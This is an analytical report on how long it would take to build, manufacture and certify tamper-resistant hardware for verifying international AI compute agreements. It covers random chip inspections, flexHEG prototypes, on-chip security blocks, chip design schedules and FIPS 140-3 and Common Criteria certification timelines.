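Inspectors would only have to examine a sample of the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes short-notice visits in which they choose chips at random from a list of identification numbers. Suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 chips has tampered with 1% of them, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Assume for now that they always recognise tampering when they see it. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all *n* chips in the sample are clean is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below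 5% when *n* reaches 299.

| Chips tampered with, out of 100,000 | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 3,000 |

The answer depends on the share of chips tampered with and hardly at all on the size of the site. This makes inspections much better suited to a treaty on very large training runs, where a cheat would need many chips, than to a rule about small runs. If inspectors visited every month, an owner who kept 1,000 altered chips in place would have a one-in-400 chance of escaping detection two months in a row.

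*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed random chip inspections to check compliance with rules on AI training, assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 299 inspections a month would keep about four inspectors busy, a trivial expense for a site whose chips cost billions of dollars. If whole racks were sealed, inspectors would have to check the seals on 267 of the site's 1,389 racks, nearly a fifth, because each rack would hold 72 chips and 1,000 altered chips could all be in 14 racks.

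The weak assumption is that inspectors always notice tampering. If they missed it half the time, they would need 598 inspections instead of 299. If the owner had a method that left no visible trace, no number of inspections would be enough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that inspections can only be so thorough, and attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. Cameras would help, but Avellar and Grunewald found that the tamper-proof kind used by the International Atomic Energy Agency is not for sale. They suggest an ordinary commercial model with a security chip, though they could not confirm that it marks its footage with the time and place.

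Access is also a political problem. The owner may worry that inspectors will steal secrets, which is one reason to remove the storage drives and take the sampled chips to a neutral site. And a government that expels the inspectors still has working accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, which is fair for the visits themselves, but the seals for AI servers still need work.

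### What developers have built so far

*flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected a coordinated effort to produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported that a proof of concept was under way by August 2024, using off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

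In November 2024 the project's developers demonstrated an early prototype, and three private funders backed a round of about $4.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $1.34 million for two projects at the company Earendil, $1.23 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design, $461,000 for the start-up TamperSec and about $1 million for university groups. The whole round was less than half the smallest budget that Petrie and Aarne later proposed for a single project.

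The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures an accelerator's power use from outside. Power readings can help show what kind of work a chip is doing and are hard to fake without physical changes. But this prototype is still far from a processor that monitors all the chip's traffic from inside a case that nobody can open undetected.

More money was on offer in 2025, when Longview Philanthropy planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million, with enclosures for leading Nvidia GPUs among its priorities. It was also considering seed funding for a new organisation that would produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. IFP called for a public programme modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. But by early 2026 the flexHEG effort appeared to have stalled, with no project active under that name. Hardware security is expensive to develop, and few customers are willing to pay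 for this level of security yet.

Work on the separate parts has continued. According to a hiring notice by Jonathan H, TamperSec is developing enclosures meant to stop attackers from altering AI chips or extracting data from them. The job included designing and prototyping the sensors, which suggests that they were unfinished. At BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, researchers showed that small detonators built into a GPU's heatsink or backing could destroy the GPU if someone tampered with it. They called the method immediately deployable, though few data-centre operators seem likely to agree.

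Demand for add-on enclosures may come from AI companies that want to protect their models from foreign governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for that purpose, requires shielded racks around the systems that handle the most sensitive models. The shielding must cut electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Shielding does not detect tampering, but a company that already has to buy special racks might pay a little more for racks that also detect it.

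None of these projects has publicly shown an enclosure that kept current accelerators running at full power and also survived an independent attempt to break in. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable enclosures as open problems. Most of the two to four years of work therefore probably remains, and it will not start until someone pays for a full project.

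### Whether owners could bypass an added part

The main objection is that equipment fitted after manufacture is easier to remove. An owner could disconnect the accelerator from the guarantee processor, attach an ordinary network card and carry on unmonitored. A more careful owner might leave the processor in place and feed it false readings. Someone could also divert a batch of chips before the enclosures were fitted. All of this is harder when the guarantee processor is part of the accelerator chip. For accelerator security in general, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* similarly requires buyers to agree the features with chipmakers before the design goes to the factory.

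Petrie and Aarne accept that a retrofit may be easier to disconnect, but reply that the enclosure is meant to prevent this. It would contain the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, so an owner would have to break in to separate them. False readings would be harder to sustain if the processor compared several sources, such as power use, network traffic and memory, because the owner would have to fake them all consistently. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction, to detect diversion.

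The reply is convincing for new chips if someone whom both sides trust supervises the installation of the enclosure. It is weaker for chips that the owner has had for years and may have altered before the enclosure went on. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of those chips first, with the same risk of missing something. Neither an enclosure nor security built into the next generation of chips would do anything about chips that the owner has hidden.

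## The view that strong protection needs new chips and most of a decade

People who expect the longest timeline doubt that anything added to an ordinary accelerator would stop a determined state, so they want chipmakers to build the protection into the chip itself. Chipmakers would have to develop the protection, manufacture the new chips and sell enough of them to replace the old ones. Published estimates for the whole process range from two to twelve years, and several depend on the same 2024 report from CNAS.

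### Why build the protection into the chip

Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but it may check the signature at only one moment. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on this check. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature. On a chip with no defence against such glitches, the check can wrongly succeed and let the altered firmware run.

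Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG's guarantee processor would be safest on the main chip, because attackers find it much harder to change signals that never leave the silicon. But putting it there requires a great deal of help from the chipmaker, and probably years of preparation for each type of accelerator.

CNAS sketched a version with one hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware, and its operating licence if it needed one, were valid and up to date. Current chips already have some of the parts, and CNAS thought firms could probably add the rest with moderate effort. It saw physical security as the main difficulty. Relying on one module also lets an attacker focus on a single target.

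### A chip with thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches removes the single target by spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as doing some of the addition or sending data left or right.

Each block does its own licence check, with its own nonce and its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's results become faulty. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to succeed thousands of times, disabling most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, whereas an attacker of a computer system usually has to succeed only once.

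The main version of the block also holds no secret. It contains only the public key for checking licences, wired permanently into the circuit, so an attacker would gain nothing from the laboratory methods that might steal a chip's signing key. The licensing authority keeps the valuable key, which signs the licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it.

The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator can need as few as 70. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up:

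10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, whose *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews such designs, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that it takes a lot of chip space to detect glitches and to disguise power use, which can reveal what a chip is computing. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, the total would be only 2.5% of the chip.

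Most of the delay would come from engineering. Designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the data passing through them, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate customers' chips from working. Petrie acknowledges both problems and accepts that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to replace older ones.

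How well the blocks would resist attack is still disputed. The most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the tiny features on leading chips, and an attacker would need thousands of precise edits on every chip, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could unlock chips in bulk. But when Ansari reviewed the design in April 2026, nobody had manufactured it or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie mainly considered a secret non-state project with about $1 billion that wanted to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and he treats a state attacking openly as a more ambitious case. The blocks might therefore fall short of the tamper-proof standard that leads people to ask for new chips.

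They also control only whether a chip is allowed to run. Petrie leaves tying licences to particular models and keeping a secure record of what the chip has computed to future work, and a treaty on training might need either.

### What each estimate includes

The CNAS figure of 18 months to four years excludes the time needed to replace older chips. In its summary, CNAS says only that developing and deploying the mechanisms would together take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

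Ansari then adds four years for the chips to become widespread enough, citing the same CNAS report. The two stages total five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+". The second stage makes up at least half of the total, yet its estimate is a single number.

The forecasting essay that estimates six to twelve years uses another CNAS figure, four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. It says this comes from a table in the full report that gives separate times for minimal and ideal solutions. The essay subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, leaving three to seven, then adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres.

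The two readings of CNAS probably refer to different standards of security. The report's summary gives 18 months to four years for "adequate hardware security", which it describes as including some tamper-proofing. Four to eight years would then be the time needed for the ideal version, which could withstand a state that doesn't care about being discovered. If so, Ansari's total is for the spread of good hardware security, and the essay's is for something close to the best that engineers could build.

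The essay's deduction of a year is hard to justify. CNAS was estimating how long the work would take leading chip firms, but the essay itself says that outside groups had led the work on tamper protection and that the flexHEG effort had stalled. Time that passes without the firms' effort should not be subtracted from the estimate. Without the deduction, the total is seven to 13 years from whenever the firms begin.

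Its estimate of how long it would take to replace existing chips is also partly a guess. The author first calculated that the industry could reproduce its existing capacity in about 1.4 years, assuming that total capacity grows by 65% a year. The old chips would still make up half of the total at that point. The author raised the estimate to three to five years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. Some increase was clearly needed, but the calculation does not determine how much.

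Petrie and Aarne made a separate estimate for flexHEGs built into the accelerator. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, counting from when a chipmaker begins active work. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by Epoch AI, for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. The new chips would therefore dominate at the frontier after 3.7 to 7.9 years, though many older chips would still work.

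*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the shortest estimate, two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to replace the world's existing chips. This estimate is for how fast governments could move with substantial political will. Two years would probably be possible only if they took older chips out of service, since waiting for those chips to become obsolete would by itself take longer.

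| Estimate | Development, years | Replacement, years | Total, years | End date if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1.5–4 | Left out | 1.5–4 | Mid-2028 to early 2031, development only |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Combined with replacement | Combined with development | 2–5 | Early 2029 to early 2032 |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 | 2.7–3.9 | 3.7–7.9 | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
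| Ansari | 1.5–4 | 4 | 5.5–8 | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Forecasting essay | 3–7 | 3–5 | 6–12 | Early 2033 to early 2039 |

"Most of a decade" fairly describes the essay's estimate and the upper ends of the ranges given by Ansari and by Petrie and Aarne. The middle of Petrie and Aarne's range is just under six years. O'Gara and colleagues considered major changes to accelerator designs less promising than other approaches because they could take several years just to reach production.

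### What could shorten or lengthen the total

The estimates that separate the two stages add their lengths together, which is right only if the second cannot start until the first has finished. This holds for any single design, because a chip must exist before it can replace older ones, but several teams can work at once. CNAS suggested that outside laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures for chip firms to integrate later.

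Suppose the security circuits take three years to reach a chip on sale, the enclosure takes five years to develop, and replacing older chips takes four. If the chipmaker waits for the enclosure before selling anything, the process takes nine years. If it starts selling in the third year and leaves room for an enclosure, the new chips could finish replacing the old ones in the seventh year. Technicians would fit enclosures to new chips from the fifth year and have two years to add them to chips already sold. This would save two years, but owners would have had some of the chips for up to four years before anyone sealed them, with the same opportunities to tamper that weaken a retrofit.

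AI tools may also speed up chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) includes an illustrative scenario in which AI shortens a custom-chip project by 32% in the next three to five years. One design-software company reports tenfold gains on some design and checking tasks, but the saving on the whole project is much smaller because it also includes manufacturing and testing the finished chip. Cutting the essay's development time by 32% would reduce its total from 6–12 years to about 5–10, since replacement would take just as long. The paper treats a higher required level of assurance as an important test of its figures, and a tamper-proof chip would need a much higher level than an ordinary one.

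Other work could lengthen the total. The essay suggests about another year if chip firms wait for governments to write the rules before committing fully. None of the breakdowns lists independent certification or activation separately.

A treaty would add another problem, because a rival state would have to trust chips it had neither designed nor made. Baker and colleagues expect that built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error in checking what chips have done, but they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They also list how to check a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. Ansari considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than opening chips one at a time, because it could affect a whole production run. Building the protection into the chip does not remove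 that threat, and could make such flaws harder to find if the security circuits are scattered through a secret commercial design. Petrie and Aarne would keep those circuits in a separate block that outsiders could inspect.

### Which mechanisms are closest to ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas with no clear route to a product. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version may be ready long before a secure one.

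| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training from its activity; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud service; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Recognising training that someone has disguised; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registers | Attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on networks between chips, outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
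| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip | Secure attestation of AI workloads; proof of how someone trained a model; flexHEGs; attestation that resists states | Off-switches in hardware; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Control of training runs by several parties | Limits on networks, built into the chip |

Ansari's conclusion that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature is mostly right. Of the six mechanisms Ansari places at the core of treaty verification, four require R&D: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is available now, and controls on chipmaking equipment and factories, some of which are already in force. Negotiators could therefore begin with inspections while engineers worked on the four that require R&D.

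States might not need new accelerators for a first agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and still found that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes would use simple verification hardware installed alongside the chips. Ansari also argues that treaties should aim for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive and might leave evidence for inspectors. If that is correct, a treaty does not require four to eight years of work on ideal tamper-proofing, at least where the parties allow inspections.

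Two of the ratings already look cautious. Ansari called location checks in software "near-term" in April 2026, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since brought them into use. Ansari rated the attestation of AI workloads as a research problem partly because Nvidia's confidential computing did not cover several GPUs working together, a limit that Vera Rubin chips have since removed within a rack. Ansari relied on published work and took the less favourable view whenever sources disagreed, which probably contributed to this caution. The low rating for flexHEGs still seems right, given how little the known prototype can do.

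### How much weight the figures can bear

All of these estimates are expert judgement, and they are less independent than they appear. Ansari and the forecasting essay both start from the CNAS report, and Onni Aarne co-wrote both that report and the estimate with Petrie. The agreement between most of the long estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

Petrie and Aarne call their design figure rough because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, although some sources put a major change at three years from design to rollout. Ansari's ratings are one person's assessment of the literature, and the development times come from other people's work. Ansari also applies the CNAS range to four mechanisms, but they are quite different and there is little reason to expect them all to take the same time. One of them, proof of training, depends largely on new mathematical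 protocols.

How the totals are calculated matters less. Adding the two shortest times, and then the two longest, assumes that both stages go well or both go badly. If the stages were independent and every time within the essay's two ranges were equally likely, the total would have a seven in eight chance of falling between seven and eleven years. But the stages probably aren't independent, since a government that cared little about the project would be slow both to fund development and to require replacement. The full range is therefore reasonable if the ranges for the two stages are.

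The order of the three views is much better supported than the dates. New silicon has to go through stages that firmware does not, and it cannot be added to existing chips. Both would be true even if every number in the estimates were wrong by half.

The estimates differ most on development time, which ranges from one year in Petrie and Aarne to seven in the essay. Estimates of replacement time range only from 2.7 to five years. Researchers can check replacement times against chip sales, and ordinary design times against past products. They have no similar record for protecting a large, hot accelerator from attack by a state, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing had worked in practice. A truly tamper-proof chip could therefore take more than twelve years, even if adequate protection arrives much sooner.

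## How long design, manufacture and certification take

The three views differ first on how much of the chip development schedule a security feature must follow. Firmware and add-on enclosures can be developed separately, but a feature inside the accelerator can't ship until the accelerator does. If buyers want independent evidence that the feature works, a laboratory must then test it and a government office must certify it. Chipmakers' release dates and much of the certification record are public.

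### From architecture to volume production

Architects first decide what the chip will contain, including how many computing units, how much memory and which security features. Engineers then write the logic, a description of the circuits in a specialised programming language. Other engineers simulate the chip to find errors. This verification is often the largest job in the project because errors are expensive to fix after manufacture. Layout engineers turn the logic into a drawing of billions of shapes and send it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

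A chip company freezes the design in stages before tape-out. It first finalizes the list of features, and later stops changing the logic except to correct errors. A root of trust has to be included before the feature list is final, because it controls how the rest of the chip starts up.

The factory then builds the chip layer by layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimates that this takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, plus about six weeks for packaging and testing. The first chips usually contain mistakes. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects avoided a second round of manufacturing, and three quarters ran late.

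In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed a mask (a stencil used to print circuits) for its Blackwell chips because too few were coming out usable. The change did not alter what the chips did, but it delayed the build-up of production by about three months.

Few makers have disclosed how long a whole project took. Google designed, verified, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months. That is very fast, but the chip was far simpler than a current accelerator and only ran models that Google had already trained. A major change to an Nvidia chip may take the three years that Petrie and Aarne reported.

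New products nevertheless appear every year, because several teams work on overlapping generations. Nvidia released Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in late 2024, an improved Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. AMD released the MI300X in December 2023, the MI325X in late 2024 and the MI350 series in 2025, and planned the MI400 series for 2026. Some products are new architectures, while others are refreshes, such as the H200, which is largely an H100 with better memory. A refresh offers much less room for new security circuits, so opportunities to add them may come only every two years.

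### A feature that misses the freeze by one month

Suppose a company begins work on a new accelerator in January 2027 and takes three years. The stage lengths below are invented, but they fit the manufacturing times above.

| Stage | Months | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | August 2027 |
| Logic design and early verification, up to the design freeze | 8 | April 2028 |
| Remaining verification and layout, up to tape-out | 6 | October 2028 |
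| Manufacture of first silicon | 4 | February 2029 |
| Testing, corrections and a second round of manufacture | 6 | August 2029 |
| Build-up to volume production | 4 | December 2029 |

The first customers receive the chip in January 2030. Suppose a security team finishes its circuit at the end of May 2028, one month after the freeze. Holding back a flagship chip for a month to include the circuit could put off billions of dollars of sales. Nvidia's data-centre business, for example, took in about $51 billion in the three months to October 2025. A chipmaker would be unlikely to accept that delay for a feature few customers had asked for.

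If the company refuses to wait, the circuit goes into the next chip, which ships in January 2031, so the one-month slip delays the feature by a year. If the next chip is a refresh that can't take the circuit, the feature arrives in January 2032, 43 months after the security team finished it.

A company that expects a rule but doesn't know its details can take the cheaper option of including a general-purpose security processor with some spare memory before the design freeze, then writing the firmware later. This would work for a licence check or a new kind of attestation report, but not for Petrie's thousands of security blocks, which have to be in the layout from the start.

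In this example, 20 months pass between the freeze and the first shipment, so CNAS's lower estimate of 18 months for new chips is possible only for a maker that has a finished design at the freeze and then has few corrections to make. The low end of Petrie and Aarne's range, one year, is less than Google needed for its first TPU and looks too short for new circuits in a leading accelerator.

### What open root-of-trust designs save

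A chipmaker can use an open design for its root of trust instead of inventing one. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that sits inside a larger chip. Its first complete version came out in 2024. OpenTitan, which Google announced in 2019 and develops with the non-profit lowRISC, began as a design for a separate security chip. The first commercial chips based on it appeared in 2024, and factory production began in 2025. Both projects publish their circuit designs and firmware, so outsiders can look for flaws before anyone manufactures a chip.

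Using Caliptra's root-of-trust design probably saves a company that starts from nothing a year or more of design and verification. Nvidia, which already has a root of trust in its accelerators, would save much less time. The larger benefit for Nvidia might be trust, since a foreign government could read Caliptra's design but not Nvidia's own.

The chipmaker still has a good deal of work to do. Caliptra needs a source of random numbers, fuses to hold its secrets, memory, and connections to the accelerator's clocks and power supply. Engineers have to lay these out for a particular factory process and verify that the rest of the chip cannot bypass Caliptra. Someone has to load the keys securely during manufacture. An open circuit design also provides no physical enclosure, and its defences against voltage glitches depend partly on how the chipmaker builds it into the chip. The circuit has to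 be ready before the accelerator's design is frozen, which is easier with a ready-made design.

A shared design also doesn't come with a certificate that every chip can use. Laboratories test a particular version of a product, and the manufacturer may claim the result only for that version. Reuse can still reduce the certification work. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (2025), who works for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, advises companies to draw the smallest practical boundary around the part they want to certify. Makers of storage drives already do this by certifying only a security block within a controller chip. Companies can also buy designs that have been through certification once, such as a root of trust from the chip-design firm Rambus. It received a Level 2 certificate in August 2024, according to *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from atsec,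 another testing laboratory.

### How FIPS 140-3 certification works

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign messages and store keys. US agencies must buy validated modules to protect sensitive data, and many private buyers ask for them too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency.

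The standard has four levels. Level 1 has few physical requirements and suits software. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence. Level 3 requires stronger physical protection, and Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys. Even Level 4 covers only the module, and does not establish that an accelerator reports its location correctly or operates within its licence.

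Before a module can pass, it needs separate certificates for its encryption algorithms and its source of random numbers, and waiting for either can delay the whole process. In February 2026 the company Geomys had finished testing the algorithms and functions of a module for the Go programming language but could not submit its report. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) explained that NIST wanted more evidence about the random numbers, apparently under unpublished test procedures.

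NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the main route:

1. The company signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory tests them against the standard.
2. The laboratory submits its report with a recommendation, and NIST collects a fee where one applies.
3. NIST makes a first check and may return the report for changes. The module then waits for a reviewer.
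4. Reviewers read the report and send comments. The laboratory answers them and sometimes has to run more tests.
5. After a final check, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes it.

Lawlor estimated that testing a Level 1 module took two to four months and the whole process took 13 to 15 months, most of it spent waiting. About 15 people were handling the reviews for both countries. Hardware at Level 2 or above also needs physical tests, for which companies must ship samples to the laboratory or have its staff visit.

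### How the queue grew and shrank

By early 2024 the programme had nearly stalled. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by the certification consultancy Corsec, reported that only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard by that February. NIST responded with interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), NIST began issuing them that June and set a final submission deadline of 1 December 2024.

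The laboratories disagreed about how much this helped. atsec thought the queue had improved a lot, while Lawlor said a year later that the measure had not significantly shortened the wait. Later evidence favours Lawlor's view. In January 2026 the programme's manager, David Hawes, said the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days (CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026)). He also said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and would have been even shorter if NIST had not lost staff.

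The number of modules in the government's part of the process peaked soon afterwards. Lawlor counted 236 in September 2025. The academic project sec-certs, which archives NIST's lists, recorded 281 on 9 February 2026 and 245 on 25 July (*FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026)). By 24 November the number had fallen to 182 (NIST (2026)).

NIST named 174 of those 182 modules, and only 12 of the 174 were still waiting for a reviewer. Eight of the 12 had joined the queue within the past month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting for 11 to 15 months.

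NIST was also issuing certificates much faster. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) lists 48 certificates from August to November 2025, or 12 a month. Between 18 March and 6 August 2026, certificate numbers rose by 304, which suggests about 65 certificates a month if NIST assigned nearly every number. In October 2025, NIST had told laboratories that it would review some modules, such as Level 1 software, more narrowly. Part of the increase may therefore come from narrower reviews, and hardware with strong physical protection might not benefit as much.

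The histories of individual modules show which stages now take the most time. The first row of the table comes from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a part of Amazon's servers, the next two from its entry for the Go module, and the last from its entry for a security module in Nvidia's Vera processor.

| Module | Joined the list | Days before review began | Days in review and comments | Total days |
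|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nitro card security engine | May 2025 | 329 | 48 | 377 |
| Go module, first version | May 2025 | 200 | 144 | 344 |
| Go module, next version | April 2026 | 80 | 118 by mid-November | At least 198 |
| Nvidia Vera security module | August 2026 | 26 | 51 by early November | At least 77 |

Amazon's module spent 87% of its time waiting for a reviewer. The second Go module waited 80 days, then spent longer in review and two rounds of comments. Four modules are too few for a reliable average, but their times fit the official totals. By late 2026 a company could expect a reviewer within weeks or a few months.

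The number of modules at the laboratory stage has not fallen in the same way. Lawlor counted 243 in September 2025, and NIST (2026) listed 226 on 28 November 2026. Two of these are security blocks that the chip firm Marvell designed to be built into other chips, and they are aimed at Level 3. They have been on the list since March 2024, longer than the whole process took for any module in the table. AMD's Versal, a family of programmable chips, was on the April 2024 list (NIST, 2024) and is on the 2026 list with a later starting date. These listings show that ending the government's queue will not by itself make hardware certification quick, although a listed module may not be in active testing, since the company may have paused to fix a fault or changed its plans.

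### Which AI chips hold a certificate

At least one leading accelerator, Nvidia's H100, has a FIPS certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced it as number 5446, at Level 2. The H100 was still in the comment stage on 25 July 2026, and atsec's list dates certificate 5445 to 28 July and 5461 to 5 August, so NIST probably issued Nvidia's around the end of July.

The H100's FIPS 140 process took about 29 months, and the chip was nearly four years old by the end. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists it as entering the laboratory stage on 22 February 2024 and still being there in August 2025. That stage therefore took at least 17 months, and the government stage no more than about a year. Nvidia had also waited more than a year after launch before submitting the chip. While the H100 was being tested, Nvidia brought out the H200, Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and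 the first Vera Rubin products.

Level 2 is also a modest standard for export controls or a treaty. It gives some assurance that the H100 implements its cryptography properly and that crude tampering would leave marks. Resisting a government laboratory that was trying to extract the signing key would be much harder. IBM's security cards for bank servers have reached Level 4, but those are small devices built almost entirely for security.

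No Nvidia GPU, AMD Instinct accelerator or Google TPU appears by name on either of NIST's lists from late November 2026. Companies can choose not to be listed, so some of these chips may be going through certification without appearing there. Some security processors in the surrounding server have been certified. AMD's, which protects the main processor that a GPU needs for confidential computing, received a Level 1 certificate for the Genoa generation in January 2025, about 26 months after those chips went on sale, and for Turin in October 2025, about 12 months after. Google received one for a module called Titan-BPN in March 2026 (NIST (2026)), though the certificate does not state which servers use it.

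Nvidia's security module for Vera, the main processor it pairs with its Rubin accelerators, is the most encouraging case because Nvidia submitted it for certification in the same year as the product's release instead of years later. By 24 November, the module was no longer on NIST's public list. It may have received its certificate, or Nvidia may have asked NIST not to display the module.

### When certification outlasts a chip generation

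In the invented calendar, first silicon arrives at the end of February 2029. If testing starts at once and the process takes 15 months, the certificate comes at the end of May 2030, five months after the first sales. If it takes 29 months, as it did for the H100, the certificate comes at the end of July 2031, seven months after the next year's chip goes on sale. Both dates assume the laboratory does not have to start again after the corrections to first silicon.

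A rule that allowed only certified accelerators would keep buyers one or two products behind. In August 2026, it would have steered them towards the H100 when Vera Rubin was already arriving. AI companies would strongly oppose such a rule, and a government in a technological race would probably give in. If the rule instead let companies sell chips before certifying them, tens of thousands could be in service before anyone found a serious fault.

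Interim certificates are a compromise, which officials adopted under pressure in 2024. It would be better to certify a small security block once and keep it unchanged through several hardware generations, so that the laboratory has less work to repeat. This approach would suit Caliptra, but improvements to the block would come more slowly.

Firmware updates cause a similar problem after certification. A certificate normally lasts five years but covers only the tested version. A company that discovers a flaw must either keep the certified firmware or install a safer version that the certificate does not yet cover. NIST has procedures for updating certificates, and Lawlor advises companies to plan for these updates over all five years.

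### High-assurance Common Criteria evaluations

Common Criteria is an international security standard. A company states what its product protects and against whom, and a laboratory tests whether the product meets that claim. Chips for passports and bank cards often undergo a high level of evaluation. For these chips, the laboratory studies the internal design, inspects the sites where engineers develop and manufacture the chip, and tries to break the chip's security. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work.

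AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of attack testing, comes much closer to what a treaty would need. Testers score each attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it requires. A smart card passes only if every attack that works is difficult enough on this scale. FIPS 140-3 at Level 2 has no equivalent, although Lawlor expects its higher levels to require more resistance to faults such as voltage glitches.

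A first Common Criteria evaluation usually takes one to two years, including preparation, and a variant of an approved chip takes less. Recent FIPS 140-3 validations have taken about as long as a first Common Criteria evaluation, but the time is spent differently. A Common Criteria evaluation is mostly expert work, so a shorter government queue would save little time.

An accelerator would probably take longer to certify than a smart card. The laboratories have decades of experience with small, low-power chips, but few have tried to attack one with 80 billion transistors. People who know how to attack the newest chips are scarce, and so are agreed methods for scoring what they find. No AI accelerator is known to have passed at this grade, so some of those methods would have to be developed during the first certification. Getting samples would be easier, since 50 accelerators at $30,000 each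 would cost $1.5 million. Two years is a sensible minimum for the first certification, and only part of that time could overlap with production.

### Checking that the factory made the right chip

Because laboratories test only samples, a rival government might suspect that the factory altered the other chips. It might also suspect that the samples contain something that isn't in the design. Researchers can check a chip by stripping it layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the original design. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried this on four chips with 40 deliberate changes and found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Leading accelerators are much larger and have far smaller features.

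The method also destroys the chip it tests, so it can only support a judgement about the rest of the batch. It requires the chipmaker's secret drawings and cannot find a backdoor that was already in them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available techniques from design to manufacture and concludes that none gives enough protection alone. It proposes combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and having neutral bodies run the checks so that companies need not reveal their designs to rivals.

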